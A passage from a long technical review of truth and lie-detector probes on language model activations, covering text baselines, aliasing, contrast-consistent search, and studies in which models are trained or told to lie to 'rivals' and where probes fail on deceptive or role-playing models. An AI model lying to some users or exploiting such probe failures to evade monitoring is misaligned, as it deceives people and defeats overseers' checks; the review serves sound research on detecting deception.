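| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

For the transfer from numbers to translations, U = (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.94. A cue about number words probably wouldn't help in judging whether "silla" means "neighbor", so this result is some of the best evidence that truth probes detect more than wording.

The floor is much lower for the other two transfers. Every sentence in the "larger than" list contains the word "larger", so that word predicts nothing. The text classifier instead learns to label a sentence "true" when the first number is high and the second is low, so it wrongly labels "Ninety-eight is smaller than fifty-two" as true. Because this rule gets nearly all of the "larger than" list right, it gets nearly all of the "smaller than" list wrong, and the floor drops to 0.00. The floor for negated cities is 0.35 because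 the classifier had memorised some pairs of a city and a country, and the negated list repeats every pair with the opposite label.

U would be misleading in such cases because, with a floor of 0.00 and a ceiling of 1, flipping a coin would recover half the headroom. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore compares these probes directly with chance. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe, at 0.07, must mostly have learned which number is larger. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same pattern in their plots of that model, where true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70-billion-parameter model the directions agreed, but a probe trained on "larger than" alone scored only 0.55.

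### When the text explains nearly everything

Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. Garg's floor, which comes from the words of the conversation, leaves these probes almost no headroom:

| Attribute | Text floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 |
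| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text contained cues to that attribute by design. Some of the cues were specific to the model that wrote the text. When the text classifier was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. The probed model may still represent who it is talking to, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether it does, because a probe could reach the same accuracy by detecting the same words as the classifier.

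### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe trained only on the labels "true" and "false" has no label for a statement the model knows nothing about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested such statements using invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They added these to new lists of true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

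A two-way probe that must choose a label will misclassify these statements, so the researchers let the probes abstain. They used conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels calibrated to contain the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contained both "true" and "false", or was empty, they counted the answer as "neither". The two-way probes still often labelled the invented statements confidently as true or false. A logistic probe's output can be close to 0 or 1 because an activation lies far from the decision boundary, even if that activation resembles nothing in the training data.

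Probes with a third class did much better. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained one classifier to separate true statements from everything else, did the same for false and "neither" statements, and combined the three. The version that used every token in the sentence also transferred best to new topics. They conclude that models encode a third signal, distinct from true and false. But the invented names, such as "Staakess" and "candigemia", are a strong surface cue, so the third classifier may detect strange words rather than missing knowledge. Statements about real but obscure places would be a better test.

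They also conclude that truth and falsehood are not encoded as opposites, partly because the directions for "true" and "false" were far from opposite, but the angle alone doesn't show this. If true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" statements at (0, 1), then true and false are exact opposites. But the direction that separates "true" from everything else with the widest margin is (1, −1), and the one for "false" is (−1, −1), which is at right angles to it. The angle they found could arise just because "neither" statements lie off the line between true and false.

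### More than wording, but not necessarily belief

A floor depends on the text features used to compute it. The classifier for the Spanish translations uses short sequences of letters, but no feature that compares the two words in a sentence. A count of shared letters would capture the resemblance between "imaginar" and "to imagine", and would probably raise the floor without any knowledge of Spanish. Garg recommends reporting several floors, from poor features to rich ones, but there is no natural limit to how rich the features should be, since a rich enough text classifier is itself a language model.

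Even if a probe beats a generous baseline, it may be detecting something other than truth. In the list of Spanish translations, truth correlates at 0.95 with the probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to the text, so a probe for plausible text could also score highly there. That probe would score poorly on the negated translations, where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones.

Models may also learn to track truth for reasons that have little to do with their own beliefs. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The model first memorised the facts and later learned to separate true from false statements along a linear direction, because this helped it predict what came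 next. A direction learned this way could represent the kind of text the model is reading as much as what the model believes.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to test detectors on models whose beliefs were better established, using 13 models with hidden beliefs that showed up in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. Across 31 open models that had only been prompted to lie, two activation probes did better the more capable the model was, but both did much worse on the 13 models with hidden beliefs. A judge that read the written reasoning of those 13 models still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there.

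## What if truth and another property agree on every training example?

A truth probe trained on well-known facts and obvious falsehoods could be detecting popular opinion instead:

| Statement | Used for | True? | Widely believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | training | yes | yes |
| Gold is a gas | training | no | no |
| Bananas are berries | testing | yes | no |
| The colour red makes bulls angry | testing | no | yes |

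The two training statements have the same label in both columns, so a researcher who wanted a probe for popular opinion would get exactly the same weights as one who wanted a probe for truth. Adding a thousand statements of this kind wouldn't help. A perfect score on held-out ones wouldn't show which property the probe had learned, because the two labels agree there as well. On the last two statements, where the labels differ, a probe for truth would score 100% and a probe for popular opinion 0%.

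Two labels are aliased if they agree on every training example. The controls for capacity and wording can't detect aliasing, because selectivity, online code length and the text floor are all computed from the label values, which are identical in the training data. To find out what the probe learned, we need examples where the labels differ.

### A search for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, a method for finding out what a model knows even when people can't supply the right answers. In Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments, the method mostly detected whether a sentence contained the word "not" rather than whether it was true.

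The method turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activation at the end of each. To remove the most obvious difference between the two, the last word, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" activation from the activation for each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts. They then trained a linear probe, whose outputs for the "Yes" and "No" texts are p⁺ and p⁻, with the loss given earlier, (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². This loss is lowest when the outputs are consistent (adding up to 1) and confident. For a new question, the probability of "yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so they scored the probe both ways round and kept the higher accuracy.

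They argued that truth has to satisfy these two conditions and that few other features in a language model are likely to. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them perfectly. Let h be any such property, for example 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. Take the probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss on each question is

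(1 − h − (1 − h))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0 = 0,

since either h or 1 − h is always 0. The loss can't go below zero, so no probe can do better. The average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is h, which means that this probe answers "yes" to exactly the questions that mention an animal.

Their second theorem covers probes with less extreme outputs. Suppose p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 for some question, which amounts to "yes". Changing them to 0.1 and 0.8 turns the answer into "no" and leaves the loss unchanged, so we can flip the answers to any questions we like at no cost. (This requires a symmetric version of the second term, because the original slightly favours low outputs.)

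### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The theorems show that such probes exist, but training might not find them, and a linear probe also needs a suitable direction in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the method finds in practice. They used pairs of texts, one calling a film review positive and the other calling the same review negative, and ended a random half of the prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed".

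For Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). The researchers trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights, and many of them distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Principal component analysis and clustering, two simpler methods that look for the main grouping in the activations, also separated the two words instead of the reviews.

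The result is surprising because both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a direction that recorded only "Banana" would raise or lower p⁺ and p⁻ together and violate the first condition. The probe needs a direction that combines the word with the answer, such as one that is high for "positive" with "Shed" and for "negative" with "Banana". Chinchilla's activations evidently contained such a direction, and it was easier to find than the review's sentiment.

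Real datasets contain opinions, though they don't have random words at the end. In the next experiment, the prompt included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but predicted the sentiment of the reviews badly. With a version of the T5 model trained on instructions, the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similarly clear result.

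In the third experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and deliberately mislabeling those about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it never stated her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the Chinchilla probes predicted her wrong answer for new texts about companies, although they did well on other topics. The two simpler methods remained accurate, and the instruction-trained T5 model did not show this effect.

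Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may not track Alice's beliefs at all. In the film experiment, a probe could succeed just by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end. A probe that tracked whether each prompt's final sentence was true could also reasonably follow Alice. The film prompt describes her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and it ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". The company prompt ends with a claim about what Alice says. These two experiments are therefore weaker evidence that the probes ignore truth, though a user still couldn't tell which property a probe was tracking.

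### Three ways to ask the same question

Farquhar and colleagues also tried prompts that a researcher might plausibly choose, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. With the default prompt, they gave the model a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. The "literal" prompt began with instructions to take each question literally and not to fall for myths. The "professor" prompt attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith.

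With Chinchilla, accuracy was poor on the default prompt and better on the other two, especially for the simpler methods. The differences were less systematic for the two T5 models, one of which mostly scored at chance. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge wouldn't depend on such instructions, and that nobody has a principled way to choose between the prompts.

Burns and colleagues had warned that their method requires a model to actively evaluate whether a text is true. An instruction to avoid myths might make Chinchilla do so, in which case the change in results would come from the model rather than the method. But a user without labels couldn't check this or know that the default prompt was the worst of the three.

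### The case for the method

On ordinary data, contrast-consistent search worked surprisingly well. Burns and colleagues tested it on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, story endings and general questions. They averaged the results over five models, leaving out a sixth because it had trained on nine of the datasets:

| Method | Uses labels? | Accuracy (%) | Spread across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
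| Asking the model, with a balanced cut-off | no | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| Contrast-consistent search | no | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Main principal component of the pairs | no | 70.1 | 4.1 |
| Logistic regression | yes | 83.7 | 2.4 |

The last column is the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, over about nine wordings per dataset. The method was about half as sensitive to wording as the model's own answers. Probes also transferred between tasks. One set, trained on product reviews, averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, so these probes must have learned more than which label was more common in their training data.

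One test began each prompt with questions answered incorrectly. The accuracy of the question-answering model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues note that examples with correct answers had much the same effect on the models, so the unusual format may have caused the drop, even though the results look as if the model kept its knowledge while giving misleading answers. The accuracy of probes on the part of the network that produces the output also fell, from 81.0% to 73.5%.

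These results are good evidence that something close to truth is often prominent in a model's activations. They are weaker evidence for the consistency argument, because the first principal component did almost as well without using consistency. Farquhar and colleagues likewise found that the two methods agreed more often than their separate accuracies would predict. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the failures occur because subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts in a pair, and the next most prominent one needn't be knowledge.

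Burns has suggested that a model may contain only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, since a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many groups and famous people believe. They seem right to be sceptical. High average accuracy would reassure someone who has labels, but the method is meant for people who have no labels to measure accuracy with.

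### A game with allies and rivals

Labels solve the problem in the "Banana" experiment because the random words disagree with the sentiment half the time. Labels don't help if another property agrees with truth on every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a single-author preprint from September, shows this with a game in which a model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and lie to a rival.

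The system prompt states a secret, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model replies with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial so that a probe can't succeed by detecting which letter comes next. There are four cases:

| Speaker | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
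| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on ally trials could be detecting either the true value or the prescribed answer. This matters because researchers often train truth probes where they expect honest answers, but the probes should ideally work on lies too. Jayabahu points out that a probe for the prescribed answer would also score below chance on a deceptive model, so such a score doesn't establish that the model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it.

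The two readings are tied together exactly. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial with true value 1, and s₀ its score on one with true value 0. As a truth probe, its AUROC is

A(truth) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀).

On rival trials the prescribed answer is always the opposite value, so the positive and negative examples swap places:

A(prescribed) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀).

The two AUROCs add up to P(s₁ > s₀) + P(s₀ > s₁) + P(s₁ = s₀), which is 1 because one of the three must happen. For example, if the probe gives 0.2 and 0.4 to two trials with value 1, and 0.3 and 0.9 to two with value 0, it ranks one of the four pairs correctly. Its AUROC is then 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer, which are two descriptions of the same result.

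### From 0.006 to 1.000

Jayabahu trained several models to play the game by rewarding the right answer to each speaker, and simply instructed others to deceive rivals. He then fitted one probe on ally trials and another on both kinds of trial, always with the true value as the label. These are the AUROCs for the true value on held-out rival trials, at the final layer:

| Model | Lies to rivals (%) | Probe from ally trials | Probe from both |
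|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100 | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6 | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7 | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, fixed answer to rivals | 46.5 | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, fixed answer to rivals | 53.5 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.006 still reflects a lot of information, since reversing the scores would give 0.994, but the reversed probe would be wrong about allies. The probe trained on both kinds of trial has to get the value right for everyone. It can't do so by adding up evidence about the speaker and the prescribed answer, because the value equals that answer for allies and is its opposite for rivals. The same problem arises when probing for a character's belief. The activations must therefore still carry the value itself, or some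 combination of the speaker and the prescribed answer from which a linear probe can recover it.

The last two models had learned to give rivals the same answer every time, which is a lie about half the time. A probe for the prescribed answer should have fallen below chance in these models too, but neither did. Perhaps the probes that inverted were following the answer the model was about to give. In these two models that answer is constant on rival trials, so it can't reverse the ranking. Jayabahu leaves this open, because a model that plays perfectly always gives the prescribed answer, so the prescribed and actual answers can't be told apart there either.

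Training on allies alone also worked at earlier layers. In the first Gemma run, the AUROC of the probe trained this way had fallen to 0.354 by layer 26 of 42 and to 0.008 by layer 27, while the probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at 1.000 from layer 4 onwards. This fits earlier results. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" was in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually still tracked what the model knew. Their best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in training. So a probe may still track the truth even when aliasing means the training data can't show which property it tracks.

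The comparison in the table isn't entirely fair, as Jayabahu points out. The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about 700 training examples, the other had about 350, and he didn't run a version with equal numbers. But I would expect a shortage of data to push a score towards 0.5, not down to 0.006. The more serious difference is that one probe was trained on rival trials with correct labels, which someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying won't have.

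The most important limit is that the prompt states the value. A probe with a perfect score may only be reading a copy of the words "set to 1", which is weak evidence of what the model believes. Jayabahu therefore wrote prompts that made the model infer the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. In an instructed Gemma model, the probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, so it can't have been copying a token from the prompt. But models in these tests lied to rivals only some of the time, and three attempts to train one with rewards failed, so the near-zero scores come only from the version with a stated value.

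We also don't know whether the model uses what the probe detects. Adding the better probe's direction to the rewarded Gemma model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

### One probe for every prompt, or a new probe for each?

Jayabahu's second experiment shows how aliasing can make a change of prompt look like a change in the model. He took Llama-3.1-8B without any reward training and told it to deceive rivals, using 15 wordings of the instruction. In this simpler version of the game, the model answered with the digit itself. A refitted probe is retrained on each wording's ally trials, while a frozen probe is trained once, here on the ally trials of one reference wording, and then scores all the others.

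Across the 14 other wordings, the refitted probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The frozen probe's ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. Five of the wordings form a scale from weak to strong:

| Instruction about rivals | AUROC, refitted |
|---|---|
| Consider whether revealing the value is wise | 1.000 |
| You may report the opposite value | 0.790 |
| Lie by reporting the opposite value (reference) | 0.998 |
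| Always lie and never reveal the value | 1.000 |
| The same, on every request and without exception | 0.080 |

The drop in the refitted probe's AUROC doesn't show that the words "without exception" made the model stop representing the truth. With the strongest wording, the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same trials, and both probes were 100% accurate on ally trials. Behaviour doesn't explain the drop either, because two wordings that made the model lie to rivals at nearly the same rate (80.3% and 80.5% of trials) had refitted AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080.

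Many directions can separate the ally trials perfectly, and small changes in the activations can decide which one logistic regression picks. The activations changed with the wording, and from layer 16 onwards they changed more on rival trials than on ally trials for all 14 wordings. When the probe is refitted, its score reflects both this change and the change in the probe. Freezing the probe removes only the second change.

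The frozen probe can still be wrong. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on the version with a stated value to the queue comparisons, one fell to 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000. The choice of reference may matter too, and he tried only one. A probe frozen from the strongest wording might have scored below chance on many of the others, giving a stable but wrong result.

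### How often "told to lie" means "lying"

Aliasing is often a matter of degree. Many lie detectors, which are probes meant to tell when a model is lying, train on pairs of instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive. The label then records the instruction, although the researcher is interested in the lie. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the two labels agree when both instructions are equally common and the second one really does call for a lie:

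γ = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where each d is the share of answers that are lies under that instruction. An instructed Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of cases when told to be honest and 68.8% when told to deceive, so γ = ½(0.882 + 0.688) = 0.785. Instructed Gemma and Qwen models that always obeyed had γ = 1, and no amount of data from them could separate lying from having received the order to lie. Even at γ = 0.99, a researcher would need about 2,500 test examples to find 25 on which the labels differ.

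### Setting truth against obedience

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a larger test also from September 2026, suggests that such confounds affect many published probes. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues asked three models to play 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. This definition is broad, since an actor playing a flat-earther isn't normally lying, but it gives a clear label.

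The researchers tested eight earlier probes and a version of one of them adapted to chats. Most initially had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama-3.3-70B. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed "You are a helpful assistant", so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When the researchers placed both the true and false answers after the same character prompt, the AUROC of the probe that adds the question "Did you lie?" after each answer fell from 0.901 to 0.328. It was 0.991 when the same answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so inserting text the model hadn't written didn't cause the drop.

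To find out what the probes were detecting, they built three tests in which truth goes against another property:

| Property | Set-up | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The model must give 7 + 6 in square brackets | (13) | [11] |
| Likelihood | Earlier rounds of a quiz reward wrong answers | less likely | more likely |
| Character's belief | Nora privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 | 42 | 13 |

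In the last test, the prompt says that the model's reply may agree or disagree with Nora, so that believing her isn't the same as obeying an instruction. The results for four earlier probes and the researchers' own, again as AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B, were:

| What the probe trained on | Characters, same prompt | Compliance | Likelihood | Character's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 0.105 | 1.000 | 0.791 |
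| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.824 | 0.069 | 0.588 | 1.000 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.141 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.032 | 0.639 | 1.000 |
| The new training set | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Compliance was by far the most common problem. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test, and that one scored 0.956 only because it tended to rank answers the wrong way round elsewhere. A model trained to be honest normally complies by telling the truth, so a probe trained on its answers can easily learn to detect compliance instead of truth.

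The new training set slightly modifies an old one. Two-thirds of it consists of true and false statements, affirmative and negated, that follow a request to state a fact. The rest are what the researchers call forced-opposite questions. For example, the model is told "No matter the question, always answer with No" and asked "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" The set includes both answers and labels "Yes" as honest because it is true, although it breaks the instruction. The models gave the obedient false answer more than 99% of the probability, so the true answer is again the unlikely one. If we count a false statement as failing to comply with a request for a fact, a probe that detected only compliance would be right on every example without the added questions, but wrong on a third of the set with them.

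The improvement seems to come from these questions. When the training set covered the same two topics as the older set of statements, adding the questions raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 1.000 on the compliance test and from 0.885 to 0.975 on the characters. Von Klinski and colleagues admit that the perfect scores on the three tests are less impressive than they look, because they designed the training set with those confounds in mind. The result for the characters is better evidence, since the training set contains no role-play.

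The benefit also carried over to two Gemma models, though less evenly. On Gemma 3 27B, the new probe reached 0.900 on the characters with a shared prompt, slightly below the 0.934 of the probe trained on paired replies, and only 0.693 on a Harry Potter wizard. On Gemma 4 31B, it reached 0.988. The "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confound tests on that model, passing each, but only 0.171 on the characters. It must have been tracking some other property that runs opposite to truth in role-play, and the researchers don't yet know what that property is.

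## How much do truth probes change when the surrounding text changes?

A truth probe's score for "The bridge is open" should fall after the sentence "Engineers closed the bridge this morning." It shouldn't change if someone misspells "bridge", rephrases the statement or puts a remark about football in front of it. If it does, the fault may lie in the probe or in the model. Bortoletto and colleagues changed their prompts about characters both by adding evidence, such as a sentence giving Noor's initial belief, and by adding irrelevant text, such as ten random tokens.

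### Evidence and gibberish

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects with pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. In one pair, the premise describes a picture of four children playing in some water, and the hypothesis is that the children are wet. Other pairs come from school science questions. For example, the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere supports the hypothesis that its days are shortest in December and counts against the hypothesis that they are shortest in June. The prompt labels each sentence correct or incorrect, and the probe uses the activation at that word. The paper tested Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two versions of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

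They scored each hypothesis alone, after the real premise, after an unrelated premise, and after a premise whose text they had replaced with random characters. If p(h) is the probe's probability for the hypothesis alone, and p(h; q) its probability after some text q, the error for an irrelevant text is

error = |p(h; irrelevant text) − p(h)| / |p(h; real premise) − p(h)|.

Suppose a hypothesis scores 0.50 alone, 0.80 after the real premise and 0.59 after random characters. The error is then 0.09/0.30 = 0.3. The ideal is 0, and an error of 1 means that gibberish moved the score as far as evidence did. For logistic regression probes on Llama-2-7B and the science questions, the averages were:

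| | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, no premise | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability, premise supports the hypothesis | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Probability, premise contradicts it | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Error, random characters | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Error, unrelated premise | 0.90 | 0.58 |

The probe trained without premises still shifted the right way in response to evidence, so a direction learned from isolated statements picks up some of what the model infers from context. But its errors were close to 1, and they stayed above 0.5 even when the probe was trained with premises.

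The errors may overstate the problem because they are averages of ratios. Suppose the real premise moves the score of one hypothesis by 0.40 and another by 0.05, while random characters move them by 0.10 and 0.09. The two errors are 0.25 and 1.8, which average just over 1, even though the real premise moved the scores more than twice as far in total as the random characters did. Schouten and colleagues leave out the most extreme ratios before averaging, which reduces this distortion but does not remove it.

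It isn't always clear how context should affect a probe's score. Schouten and colleagues also labelled some of the premises incorrect in the prompt. If a model follows that label, it should stop treating the premise as support for the hypothesis. If it relies instead on what it learned in training, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, it should ignore the label. Both policies are reasonable, and no probe can satisfy both. For the two probes in the table, supported hypotheses scored about 0.60 after a premise labelled incorrect, between the scores for no premise and for a premise labelled correct. In the later layers, the instruction-trained OLMo followed the label more than the base model did.

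The researchers also tested whether the model uses these directions when it combines the two sentences. In Llama-2-13B, they took premises that the prompt called correct, shifted their activations towards "false" along a probe's direction, and measured the hypothesis along the same direction. Hypotheses that the premise supported became less probable and those it contradicted became more probable, as would be expected if the model now treated the premise as less likely to be true. If the shift had only spread from the premise to the hypothesis, both would have become less probable. The largest change was about ten percentage points, whereas real premises moved the scores in the table by 26 to 42 points in the smaller Llama-2. The direction therefore probably carries only part of a premise's influence.

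### Typos, Yoda and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, rewrote the statements themselves. They added increasing amounts of typos and stray punctuation, negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and reordered their words to sound like Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They trained and tested new probes on each rewritten version, so a lower score can't come from applying a probe trained on the original statements to the rewritten ones.

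They measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model by its perplexity. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N, this is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(u_i | the tokens before it)).

If a model gives three tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. If a typo lowers the last probability to 1/512, the perplexity rises to 16. OLMo's training data is public, and Haller and colleagues confirmed that statements with high perplexity for OLMo contain word sequences that are rarer in that data.

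They then fitted a line to the relationship between a probe's AUROC and average perplexity across the versions. A slope of zero would mean that unfamiliar wording makes no difference. These are the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Dataset | Method | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Simple true or false statements | linear probe | −0.43 |
| Simple true or false statements | neural network probe | −0.46 |
| Simple true or false statements | asking the model "true or false?" | −0.64 |
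| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | neural network probe | −0.47 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | neural network probe | −0.77 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | neural network probe | −1.76 |

All three methods started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the simple statements. With the neural network probe, slopes ranged from −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested.

The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size is hard to judge. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised. If they had standardised both variables, each slope would equal a correlation and couldn't be below −1, so they must have used another scale. They also report a slope of −0.53 for MMLU in a later analysis of what appears to be the same model, probe and data. The slopes therefore can't be converted into lost points of AUROC, and the claim that the largest model is the least robust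 needs more evidence.

Unfamiliarity also doesn't explain every result. Translation barely raised perplexity, but it lowered the AUROC more than that small rise would predict. Negation changed neither perplexity nor AUROC. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had failed on negations, but a probe refitted on negated statements separates true from false about as well as before negation, so the model's activations still contain that information.

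Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is itself shallow and tied to familiar wording. They support this by showing that AUROC fell at nearly the same rate on MMLU questions the model answers correctly in their original form as on the full set. But the experiment can't separate brittle knowledge from a failure to understand the altered text. Heavy typos may stop the model from recognising which city or animal a statement is about, and its own answers to "true or false?" got worse too. A useful control would be to have the model rewrite each damaged sentence in standard English, then probe only the ones it can restore.

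### Two paraphrase tests with opposite results

Paraphrases avoid most of that difficulty because they remain normal sentences. Two studies from 2026 nevertheless reached opposite conclusions about whether probes survive them.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate correct from incorrect answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. They wrote five paraphrases of each answer, and a probe reached an AUROC of 0.926 on paraphrases it hadn't seen. That is within the range their probes reached on the original answers, which was 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models.

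*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested a different kind of probe, one that distinguishes two fine-tuned versions of the same model. For each of five models, Zolfaghari trained an "honest" version on correct answers and a "dishonest" version on plausible wrong ones, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. A linear probe separated the two versions' activations with an AUROC of at least 0.9997, but on paraphrased questions the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

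| | Cho and colleagues | Zolfaghari |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe separates | correct and incorrect answers | a model trained on correct answers and one trained on wrong answers |
| What changes | the wording of the answer | the wording of the question |
| Kind of rewording | five paraphrases per answer | new words, new sentence structure, or translation there and back |
| AUROC on original wording | 0.80 to 0.97 | 0.9997 to 1.000 |
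| AUROC after rewording | 0.926 | 0.52 to 0.59 |
| AUROC on other datasets | 0.39 to 0.66 | 0.91 to 1.00 |

Zolfaghari's probe may not be detecting honesty at all. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari trained pairs of add-ons on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could still tell the two add-ons in a pair apart with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00. Evidently, any two add-ons leave distinct traces in the activations. The direction of these traces was quite different from the honesty direction, but the traces alone would be enough for a nearly perfect score.

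Zolfaghari concludes that the honesty direction is tied to the wording of the training questions. That conclusion fits badly with the last row of the table, where the same direction transferred almost perfectly from TruthfulQA to MMLU in four of the five models, although the two sets of questions share little wording. If the direction works on entirely new questions, it should still work when a few words are replaced with synonyms. The strength of the rewording also made almost no difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.587 after replacing individual words, 0.593 after restructuring the sentences and 0.579 after translating the text into another language and back.

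A change in the set-up could explain both oddities. Zolfaghari warns that the add-ons in the paraphrase test may have had different training settings, because the original computing environment was lost. If the direction came from one pair of add-ons and the test used another, the score could have collapsed even on the original wording. Zolfaghari compares the paraphrase scores with the main results, not with scores for the same 106 held-out questions before rewording. Without a comparison on the same questions, we can't attribute the drop to the paraphrases.

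Cho and colleagues' result is easier to trust as a test of wording. Their general procedure puts all examples about a question on the same side of the train-test split, so the probe is tested on new questions as well as new phrasing. But the result can't rule out the plausibility of the answer as an explanation, as they take it to do, because paraphrasing barely changes plausibility. "Sydney is Australia's capital" is about as plausible as "The capital of Australia is Sydney". They add that the activations of paraphrases of one answer cluster together, but this would happen even if the activations encoded only the topic.

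The same paper's transfer results suggest that surviving a paraphrase is fairly weak evidence that a probe will work on other datasets. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets at once raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-trained models, so the other datasets also had a correctness signal, but the TruthfulQA probes had learned the wrong direction for it.

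### Asking whether a statement is correct

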